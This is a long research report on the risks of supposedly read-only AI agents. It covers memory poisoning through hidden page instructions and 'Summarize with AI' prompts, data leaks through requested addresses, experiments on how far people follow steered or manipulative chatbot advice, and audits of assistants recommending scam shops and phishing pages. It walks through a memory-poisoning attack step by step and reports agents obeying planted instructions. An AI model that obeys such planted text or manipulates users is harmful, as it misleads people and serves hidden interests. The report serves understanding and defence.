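A fact-checker looks for evidence against the statements in an answer. If a magnesium supplement has ten reviews and an agent receives only three, it might recommend the supplement because three buyers slept better. The checker would find three genuine reviews and pass the answer. It would also pass an answer advising against the supplement because three buyers had cramps. The fault is that the three reviews don't represent all ten, and the checker misses it because the answer doesn't mention the other seven.

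Defences against planted content fail for the same reason. The reviews contain no commands, checking their source would confirm that they are real, and three independent customers satisfy a rule requiring corroboration. A broader statement, such as "buyers sleep better on this", is easier to check, but only if the checker has all ten reviews.

A developer has to compare selections to find the skew. Shuffling the results and asking again shows whether their order changed the recommendation. Shuffling can't recover a missing review, so the agent also needs to query another search provider, sort by lowest rating, or look up the number of reviews and the distribution of their scores. This works only if another source has what the first one left out. If the shop is the only place that collects reviews and it deletes the bad ones, the agent has nothing to compare the remaining reviews with.

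## Memory and outgoing requests in agents labelled read-only

An agent that can only search and open pages may still write to its own memory. Many assistants now save notes about a user between conversations, so that the user doesn't have to repeat a food allergy or the details of a project. Permission schemes mostly define writing as changing something outside the agent, so saved notes don't count. But a note the assistant saves while reading a page can bias its answers weeks later, when the page is no longer in its context window.

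### How a note outlasts the page

Suppose the man with insomnia asks his assistant to summarize an article on the magnesium seller's website. The article contains a hidden instruction for AI readers to remember that their user prefers the seller's products.

1. The assistant reads the article, including the hidden line, and writes the summary.
2. The assistant, or a separate program that reviews the conversation, saves a note that he prefers this seller for supplements.
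3. A month later, he asks which vitamin D to buy. The memory system finds the note because it concerns supplements, and adds it to the context window along with his question.
4. The model takes the note for his own preference and recommends the seller's vitamin D.

The answer links to pages the assistant read that day, but not to the article. If he asks the assistant why it chose this brand, it may reply that he prefers the brand, because that is recorded in its memory. The seller also benefits because the note doesn't have to rank in the search results each time he asks a question, as planted pages usually do.

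### Promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that told AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The researchers found the prompts by reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days.

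The companies mostly placed the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction for future conversations. In one case, the instruction was to remember a financial blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". The most aggressive prompts were meant to put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

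All the companies were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites. Free software for adding these buttons was already available, and its promoters called it a way to "build presence in AI memory". In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), the security writer Schneier compares the practice to search engine optimization and expects it to become big business.

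Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether any later answer or purchase changed. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer work in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after one click is hypothetical. Each click can affect only one person's assistant, and the trade publication Search Engine Land points out that the buttons don't change Google's rankings or retrain any model.

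The buttons have one advantage over text hidden in a page, because their prompt reaches the assistant as the user's own message. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment with invented substances, planted text had much more influence when it came from the user than from a search result.

### From saved note to changed answer

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages that Microsoft's count leaves out. They hid a command in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then checked whether six models saved a false note about the user. When models managed their own memory, the rate at which they saved false notes about preferences, beliefs or style ranged from 64.2 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8 percent (GPT-5.5). When a separate program managed the memory, rates ranged from 13.6 to 86.4 percent. Promotional notes were among the easiest to plant.

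These high rates depended on careful wording. The researchers had one model revise the command repeatedly while another criticized its failures. A simpler attack, which put the message in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save the note only 4.2 percent of the time.

They then started new conversations without the document. The memory system retrieved the false note for 90 to 95 percent of questions on a related topic, but for only 3 to 8 percent of unrelated ones. When a related question led the system to retrieve the note, it changed the model's behaviour in 42 to 85 percent of conversations. Across all the stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of related conversations and at most 1 percent of unrelated ones. The seller's note would therefore probably affect an answer about vitamin D but not one about car insurance.

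Most of these tests used simulated memory systems. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on the companies' own websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the note in 24 of 25 cases. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, the results show that live products are vulnerable but not how often a typical attack would succeed.

Marking outside text as untrusted and telling the models not to save anything from it cut how often GPT-5.5 saved the note to 1.8 percent, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved it 68.2 percent of the time. The marking probably wouldn't help against a "Summarize with AI" button, because the button's prompt doesn't arrive as outside text.

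### Differences between memory designs

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text over many more sessions and compared five memory designs. Their agents did a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace messaging. The researchers planted an instruction in one tool result, usually in the first task. Every later task started with a fresh context window, so the instruction could influence the agent only through memory.

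The table shows the share of later tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted. In the first two columns of figures, all the tasks in a series were of the same kind. For the "optimized" column, another model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory design.

| Memory design and what it stores | One kind of task, basic text | One kind of task, optimized text | Mixed tasks | Mixed tasks, after about 48 ordinary conversations |
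|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM: linked notes on each session | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti: facts about how people and things are related | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta: a core that the model always sees, plus searchable archives | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0: facts extracted from each session | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora: extracted facts linked to the original sessions | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

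Only the travel goal, to have the agent recommend a particular hotel, involved steering advice. The other three were to send an email, transfer $10 and send a message, which a read-only agent couldn't do. The averages are therefore better evidence of how long planted text survives than of how often it changes advice.

Much of the difference between designs comes from what they return to the agent. With the basic text, A-MEM and Memora returned planted material in more than 80 percent of later tasks, because both can supply large parts of an old session. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but returned only short extracted facts, which often left it out. Mem0 saved the instruction in only 60.8 percent of runs.

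The mixed series ran for up to 60 sessions, and with four of the designs, the planted text had less effect as sessions passed. With Letta, it still affected about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions later, because Letta's core memory goes into every context window. But when ordinary conversations had already filled the memory, the planted text was rarely retrieved and affected no later task. A new user's assistant may therefore be easier to steer than one with a long history.

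An instruction that affects few tasks can still affect many runs. With Memora and a long history, the instruction affected 5.3 percent of later tasks, but 45.2 percent of runs had at least one affected task. As in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, the effect was mostly limited to the original subject. In the mixed series without the long history, the instruction influenced 11 to 38 percent of later tasks of the kind it targeted and 0 to 6 percent of the others.

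The agents also copied planted text into new notes as they worked. With the optimized text, the agent retrieved at least one copy or rewritten note in 37 to 63 percent of the tasks in which it retrieved any planted material. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize, but someone who deletes the original note may leave a copy behind.

A test that ends after one conversation can miss most of the cases where an agent obeys an instruction it has read. With the optimized text and A-MEM, the agent obeyed the instruction in 19.4 percent of the tasks where it first read the text, but in 44.0 percent of later tasks. The later rate was higher for all five designs, probably because the optimization rewarded later effects.

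Planted records can also make up much of what an agent retrieves, even when genuine records far outnumber them. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied a GPT-4o data-analysis agent that looks up records of past successes and imitates them. They gave it 100 ordinary records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check. They worded the unsafe records like common requests and tagged them "validated" and "safe". Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9 percent) were planted.

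This was a small test on an older model, and it measured only which records the agent retrieved. The agent also built the poisoned memory by running code from a file, which a strictly read-only agent couldn't do. Srivastava and He suggest having the agent sign the records of tasks it has completed and ignore any record without a valid signature. That would block records inserted by an outsider, but it would do less against a false preference that the assistant itself saved after reading a page, because the assistant might sign that note too. Recording which page each note came from would help more in that case.

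### Leaks through outgoing requests

A read-only agent also sends information out. To open a page, it sends the page's address to the website, which usually logs the addresses visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to trick an agent into requesting an address that contains private information, such as the user's email address. The user may not notice, because the agent can make the request in the background.

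Memory gives an agent more information that it could leak. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, in which 28 percent of the entries included information that European privacy law treats as sensitive.

OpenAI's agents open an address automatically only if it is already in an independent index of the public web, since such an address is unlikely to include one user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere. OpenAI applies the same safeguard to the searches that its Deep Research product sends.

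Anthropic limits its page-fetching tool to addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results. It still warns developers that the tool can leak data if an agent handles untrusted content alongside sensitive information. The software developer Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a way around the limit in Claude's chat product.

None of these limits prevents influence harm, which can happen even when nothing private leaves the conversation. OpenAI says its address check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, so the magnesium seller's page would pass as long as its address was already public. Turning memory off reduces both risks, because the assistant has less private information to leak and can't carry a planted preference into the next conversation. However, the user loses the convenience of an assistant that remembers.

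### What an accurate label would state

A search tool can correctly be labelled read-only under the Model Context Protocol even if the assistant using it saves notes from every page. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session, which a label on one tool can't show.

Developers have submitted five formal proposals for new labels or related features. *Deep Dive* (2026), an article by the software vendor MCPProxy, describes another, which would label tools that access private data, tools that can send data out and tools whose effects a user can undo. Those labels would help with leaks, but none shows whether the assistant keeps what it reads or who will act on its advice.

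An accurate label would have to describe the whole agent and cover four things:

| Part of the label | What it would state | Entry for the supplement assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sources read | Whether the agent reads only approved documents or also pages that strangers can write | The open web, including shops and forums |
| Memory kept | What it saves, for how long, and whether each note records its source | Preferences, until the user deletes them, with no source |
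| Requests sent | Which outside addresses it can contact, and what private data it holds at the time | Any site in its search results, while it holds notes on the user's health |
| Audience advised | Who acts on the answers, on what subjects, and whether anyone qualified checks them first | A member of the public choosing pills at home, with no check |

Labelling a tool doesn't enforce any of this, and the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or isolation for anything that must be guaranteed. The developer of a search tool couldn't fill in the last row, because either a pharmacist or the man with insomnia might use the tool. The company that offers the assistant would have to fill it in.

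## How far people follow steered advice

Rating read-only access as low risk assumes that people catch enough bad recommendations for steered advice to have almost no effect on what they do. Experiments with ordinary users mostly contradict this. In many of these experiments, however, researchers told the model to persuade or mislead people, which differs from a planted page misleading an honest agent.

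### A choice of books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

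One group used a search page that put two sponsored titles at the top of every ten results. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time it searched the catalogue, the chatbot received five books, one of them sponsored.

| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
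| Search placement | Ranked them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first and described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Followed instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Followed instructions to persuade without letting people notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

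The detection score measures what share of the products a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own. The gap of 4.4 percentage points between the two placement conditions was not statistically significant, although chat placement beat the 20 percent expected by chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, and the five models were about equally persuasive. The order of results alone had a much larger effect in the voting experiments on the search engine manipulation effect, but in those experiments the whole first screen could favour one candidate.

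Participants made sponsored choices 5.7 points less often with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still have a small benefit, because Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points. They also ran the labelled condition two weeks after the unlabelled one.

Concealment reduced the chatbot's success by about a third but roughly halved the detection score. Only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias in the open persuasion condition, and 14.6 percent under concealment. Those who noticed usually named the right products. Most people therefore missed the bias because they never suspected anything, so they had no reason to look for a second opinion.

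After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent of people in each condition kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so many probably cared little which book they got. They might have resisted the chatbot's persuasion more if they had been choosing a medicine or a pension.

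Steering someone towards a randomly chosen book does little harm, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested choices with one good option and three harmful ones. The 233 participants discussed imaginary purchases or personal conflicts with either a neutral chatbot or a manipulative one with a hidden aim. In the personal conflicts, 42.3 percent of choices moved to a harmful option after a chat with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 12.8 percent after a neutral one. For purchases, about 60 percent did so with the manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the neutral one, 28.3 and 35.8 percent.

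The neutral chatbot moved 31.7 percent of purchase decisions to the best option, compared with 5.3 percent for the manipulative one. Steered advice can therefore lead a person to a bad option and also deprive them of the good advice an honest agent would have given.

### Which condition a misled agent resembles

The persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' experiment came from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot and writes its instructions, not from a planted page. An agent with honest instructions and poisoned sources hasn't been told to sell anything, and if the user asks whether a better product exists, it will try to answer truthfully. In that respect, it resembles the chat placement condition, where people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance.

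But the chatbot in that condition described every book neutrally, whereas a misled agent recommends the planted product. Models in FORGE embellished the fakes they recommended, and agents that believed false safety warnings ruled out established businesses. These answers resemble those of the persuading chatbots, which described unsponsored books flatly and attached caveats and warnings to them far more often than to sponsored ones. Both habits predicted choices of sponsored books better than praise did. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this link may not be causal, but it suggests that an invented warning about rival products could influence buyers as well as agents.

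The share of people who would follow a misled agent's advice is probably between the 26.8 percent for chat placement and the 61.2 percent for open persuasion. The concealed condition, at 40.7 percent, may be closest in tone because its chatbots wrote more restrained answers, but they still had a sales target and could adapt their arguments to each reader. To test this directly, researchers could give an honest shopping agent planted reviews of randomly chosen books and count how many people picked those books.

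No published study appears to have tested how a planted page read by an honestly instructed agent affects a person's decision. Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Illusion of Choice*. They gave people a retrieval system with poisoned sources and an artificial decision task with known right answers. Manipulation reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding for them by up to 28. After new evidence, the agents corrected their first decision 93 percent of the time, while people did so 40 percent of the time. However, the system's instructions also told the model to reframe the evidence strategically, so the results don't show what effect the poisoned sources would have had alone.

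*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied the information itself. Participants read AI search results that either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, an electoral system few of them knew well. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. This setup is closer to an honest agent with skewed sources, but the experiment measured opinions and participants made no decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in behaviour as well as belief, but it compares talking to a model with reading information cards and does not vary the model's sources.

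### Slanted summaries in search results

An AI summary on a search page doesn't converse with the reader or adapt its arguments. Xu, Dash and colleagues showed mock results pages on four debated health topics to 2,004 people (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Some pages had a summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and the control pages had none.

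The summaries moved attitudes in the direction of their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile.

The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries about harms shifted both by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. Summaries about benefits shifted them by less than a tenth, which could be due to chance. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but its position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support.

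One slanted paragraph therefore has a modest effect on opinions and perhaps less on behaviour. The much larger effects in the book experiment probably came from the task as well as the persuasion, because people had to choose from a list of books they had no settled view on. Someone who asks an agent to name a product is in the same position.

An AI's wording may also sway people when nobody has tried to slant it. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which participants were much more likely to express interest in a product after reading an AI-generated summary than after reading a human-written review.

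### Citations and good explanations

Citations let readers check an answer, but they also reassure readers who don't check. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines, and rated how much they trusted each answer.

People trusted the same text less when they thought AI had produced it. Adding references raised their trust, and invalid or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. Using colour to show how certain the model was lowered trust, whether the model was confident or not. These findings are about trust rather than decisions, though people who trusted AI answers more also spent less time evaluating them.

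A link to the magnesium seller's page could therefore make the recommendation more convincing to a man who never opens it, even though the page is the recommendation's weakest point.

Fluent explanations have a similar effect. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people answers to exam questions with short explanations written by a model. Each participant saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, people who said they were relying on the explanation gave wrong answers an average trust score of 4.53 and correct answers 4.59, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

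These scores are lukewarm, and participants rated their trust without choosing an answer themselves. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations. Still, people who judged an answer by its explanation couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Neutral explanations with citations or statistics were among the most effective, and assistants normally write this way. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse.

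In a study of 304 people, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 2025) likewise found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers were less likely to make someone switch sides. An agent that says a planted claim is "probably" true may therefore convince more people than one that states it with certainty.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

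*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to ignore an agent that keeps giving bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong. In the first four conversations, a chatbot was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had answered.

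In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot won the fifth argument 95 percent of the time if it had been right in the first four, and 61 percent if it had been wrong in all of them. In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers, and the chatbot won 90 percent of the time after four right answers and 89 percent after four wrong ones. Those rates are high partly because participants were unsure about the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent of participants in the first experiment would have switched sides by chance.

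The third experiment was a harder test. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants in conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not see them |
|---|---|---|
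| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Seeing the correct answers protected people from a bad adviser. When people didn't see them, the gap between 38 and 48 percent for chatbots with different records could be chance. Some participants got only a hint that stated the supposedly correct answer, without reasons, instead of a conversation. Across all records and both feedback conditions, hints succeeded 17 percent of the time and conversations 42 percent, so the arguments made a large difference.

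The fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to defend. The chatbot won 83 percent of all its conversations, and the humans won 65 percent of theirs. Trust in the chatbot was already high in the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

An agent that reads a planted page is in some ways more dangerous than the chatbot that was always wrong, because most of its other advice is good. When participants in the fourth experiment saw the correct answers, the chatbot won the last argument 90 percent of the time if its earlier answers had all been right, and 55 percent of the time if its record was mixed. In the same way, the honest answers the man has already received make him more likely to believe the magnesium seller's claim.

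However, Jones and colleagues told the chatbot to win the argument and allowed it to lie, and participants couldn't look anything up. In experiments by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School, the chatbot only had to give a confident answer. Participants solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong but a little thought reveals the right one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). They could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, but didn't know that the researchers had programmed it to be wrong some of the time.

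The 1,372 participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Anyone could have checked these answers on paper, but few people can check a claim about a supplement's purity.

### Browsing after a recommendation

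Outside an experiment, people can ignore or forget a recommendation. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied the browsing and the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations of people who had agreed to share them. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a marketing-analytics firm that sells studies of how AI affects consumers and so has a commercial interest in the results.

They looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it online. They compared the next seven days with seven-day periods two, three and four weeks earlier.

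| What the person did within seven days | Earlier periods | After the recommendation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 |

If 1,000 people received such a recommendation, about 10 more than usual would look at the brand on a retailer's site within a week. Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases, so the number of extra sales is unknown. They also missed anything people did in shops or apps, or after the week ended.

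The study is observational, since nobody assigned the recommendations at random. Someone who already wanted a particular brand of running watch might steer the conversation towards it and then search for it anyway. Two comparisons make this less likely to be the full explanation. A neutral mention of a brand had less than half the effect of a recommendation, and rival brands left out of the same answers gained at most 0.6 points. But neither comparison rules out that a sudden interest in one brand caused both the recommendation and the search.

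These effects are much smaller than the 61.2 percent in the book experiment, but the two studies measure different things. Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book on the spot, so the result shows which option people take once they are choosing. The browsing study also counts people who asked out of curiosity and did nothing. A man who can't sleep and wants pills tonight is more like the people in the book experiment. The browsing figures are a better guide for a seller hoping to reach everyone who asks about magnesium. Most recommendations in the browsing study were presumably honest, and the study doesn't show whether people treat steered ones differently.

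### Labels and warnings

Salvi and colleagues found that "Sponsored" labels barely reduced persuasion, and other experiments help explain why. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. Nearly everyone (97.8 percent) remembered the label afterwards, so they had noticed it and were persuaded anyway. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its effect.

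*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flattered its users. Among 2,610 people, the warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with these notices and 15.3 points without them.

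Warnings seem to work better when they identify what the chatbot is trying to do than when they describe the chatbot itself. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label learns that a company paid for a book's position, but not that the lukewarm description of the next book is also part of the sales pitch.

These warnings would all be hard to apply to planted content. The company that runs the supplement agent doesn't know about the seller's page, so it has no sponsorship or persuasive intent to disclose. It could truthfully label the answer as AI-generated, but that label had no measurable effect. A tool that flags manipulative tactics might find nothing, since the agent may report an invented laboratory test in a neutral tone. A notice that the only evidence for the test comes from the seller's website would be more useful, but none of these experiments included one.

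### What raises or lowers uptake

Knowing the subject protects people more consistently than anything else in these studies. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on their own knowledge gave correct answers a trust score of 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47, a much wider gap than among people who relied on the explanation. However, only about a fifth of the responses came from people relying on their own knowledge. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower for easy questions than for hard ones. Slanted information about ranked-choice voting had less effect on people with prior exposure to that system, and summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

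This kind of knowledge is different from having heard of the brand. Iannelli and Ai used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of fame and found no sign that recommendations worked better for obscure brands than for famous ones. But most brands on their list were recognizable, so they couldn't test how people respond to unknown ones.

The evidence on trust is less consistent. Xu and colleagues found that several effects of AI summaries were stronger among people who trusted AI more. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information, while a general belief that machines are reliable made them more susceptible. What people say about an adviser can also differ from what they do. Jones and colleagues found that participants who received no feedback noticed that the always-wrong chatbot made more mistakes than the always-right one, yet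 followed both equally often.

Higher stakes should make people more careful, but the experiments offer only small rewards. Shaw and Nave paid some participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised rejection of bad advice from 20 to 42 percent. The same participants got both the bonus and the feedback, so either could have caused the improvement.

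*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives better evidence of how much paying people for accuracy helps. The researchers chose a model that usually got their questions wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people answered 27 percent correctly without AI and 9 percent with it. Paying for accuracy raised the score with AI only to 16 percent. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 percent without AI to 3 percent with it, and payment raised that only to 8 percent. Many people who would have said they didn't know gave a wrong answer instead. The model was just bad at the questions, so this experiment is closer than most to the case of an honest agent that has read something false.

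Quick, clear feedback helps people notice bad advice. A programmer who pastes in an agent's code may see an error within seconds. But the man with insomnia may sleep better or worse for many reasons, and if the pills do nothing, he may blame his coffee. He would never learn that the laboratory test was invented, so a month of bad results might not make him doubt the agent's next answer.

The participants were mostly students and paid online volunteers, so these experiments provide little evidence about trained reviewers, such as bank staff who check an agent's memos against a client's documents.

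Checking a recommendation is harder for the public than it looks. In the browsing study, people most often responded to a recommendation by searching for the brand by name, and few reached the brand through links in the answer. That search brings up independent reviews for an established brand, but a new brand's name may be a data void, a search term with little written about it, and the search will then bring up the seller's own pages.

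## What audits of deployed assistants have found

Auditors ask a set of questions to assistants that the public already uses and check the answers. They usually plant no content, so the results reflect the live web and whatever safeguards the assistant has. Most auditors can't see which pages the model read, so they report the share of all answers that contain something bad. This figure combines how often the model encounters bad content with how often it adopts that content in its answers.

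### Where to buy a brand

In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about shopping for 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and much smaller names. The questions included which websites are best for buying a brand and whether it ships internationally (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds.

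Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9 percent of the assistants' answers included a risky site. The rate was 15 percent for Perplexity, 8 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for Gemini. Podqi's definition of "risky" covered shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over. Podqi counted every mention, including those that came with a warning.

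Of the answers that mentioned a risky site, 57 percent recommended shopping there, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent advised against it. Roughly 5 percent of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned users in 24 percent of its answers that mentioned one, so the other two assistants must have done so in only a few percent of theirs. The 57 percent leaves out every case in which a model read a risky page and didn't mention it, so it doesn't measure how often a model that reads a risky page goes on to recommend the site.

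When asked about regional shops and international delivery, assistants gave risky sites 16 percent of the time. Some made up regional websites for brands that had none. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands, which fits FORGE's finding that models resist fakes better in familiar markets.

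*Podqi*, an entry in Stanford Law School's directory of legal technology firms, describes a platform that monitors infringements of intellectual property, gets them taken down and seeks compensation. Brands that worry about fake shops are its natural customers, so Podqi has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, it reported that the share of risky answers fell from 12 to 7 percent between the two rounds. Both rounds took place in the same month, so the figures may already be out of date.

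### Where to log in

In June 2026, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7 percent of the 2,905 answers, or about 50. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo that steals passwords. Another assistant recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the retailer Kohl's.

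Podqi's rate is about five times as high as Netcraft's, but the two companies counted different things:

| | Podqi, as reported by Antipov | Netcraft |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Where to buy 151 brands, large and small | How to reach large banks' and retailers' accounts |
| Sites counted | Fake shops, suspected counterfeits, abandoned addresses | Live sites under an attacker's control |
| Answers | 6,795 | 2,905 |
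| Share with such a site | About 9% | 1.7% |
| Share of all links | Not reported | 0.28% of 20,706 |

A fake Wells Fargo page has to compete with a real one that thousands of other sites link to. A small clothing brand may have one genuine site and no regional ones, so a question about its shop in another country can be a data void. Podqi's rate is also higher because its broader definition includes abandoned addresses, which may do no harm for years. The low share of malicious links in Netcraft's test understates the danger to users, because answers contained seven links on average and a single malicious link is enough to put a user at risk.

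In 2025, Netcraft found that 34 percent of the websites cited in answers did not belong to the brand in the question. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent found in 2026. The earlier test used assistants without web access, and most of the wrong addresses were unregistered or unused ones that the models had made up, while the 2026 links led to working sites that criminals controlled. Netcraft concludes that the main problem has moved from invented addresses to bad pages on the current web. It recommends that brands look for such pages and have them removed, which is a kind of protection it sells.

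Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study, which found that AI search engines filter out 99.78 percent of traditional search spam. But text written specifically for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

### Cloned shops and malicious downloads

Other reports start from an attack and trace it back to the assistant, so they can't show how often assistants are affected. In Britain, the free scam-checking service Ask Silver learned from its users that AI tools were recommending copies of real shops. The copies take payment for goods that never arrive. National Trading Standards' *'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a joint statement with Ask Silver, lists five fake web addresses, four of which imitate the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley.

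According to the statement, AI recommendations send "hundreds of visitors per day" to these sites, but it doesn't explain how Ask Silver measured this or give the number of visitors who paid. The statement also attributes the problem to criminals who insert documents into models' training data. It cites research showing that such attacks are possible, but doesn't establish that one happened here. An assistant that found a cloned shop through an ordinary web search would make the same recommendation, and putting up a website is much easier than altering a model's training.

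In May, Microsoft (2026) described a more dangerous scheme. Criminals copied the download sites of free utilities such as HWMonitor, which displays a computer's temperature. They chose programs popular with owners of powerful graphics cards. The download contained the real program and a hidden file that installed remote-control software. The criminals then used the graphics card to mine cryptocurrency, pausing whenever the owner was using the computer heavily. Microsoft warns that the same remote access could later be used to steal data or deploy ransomware.

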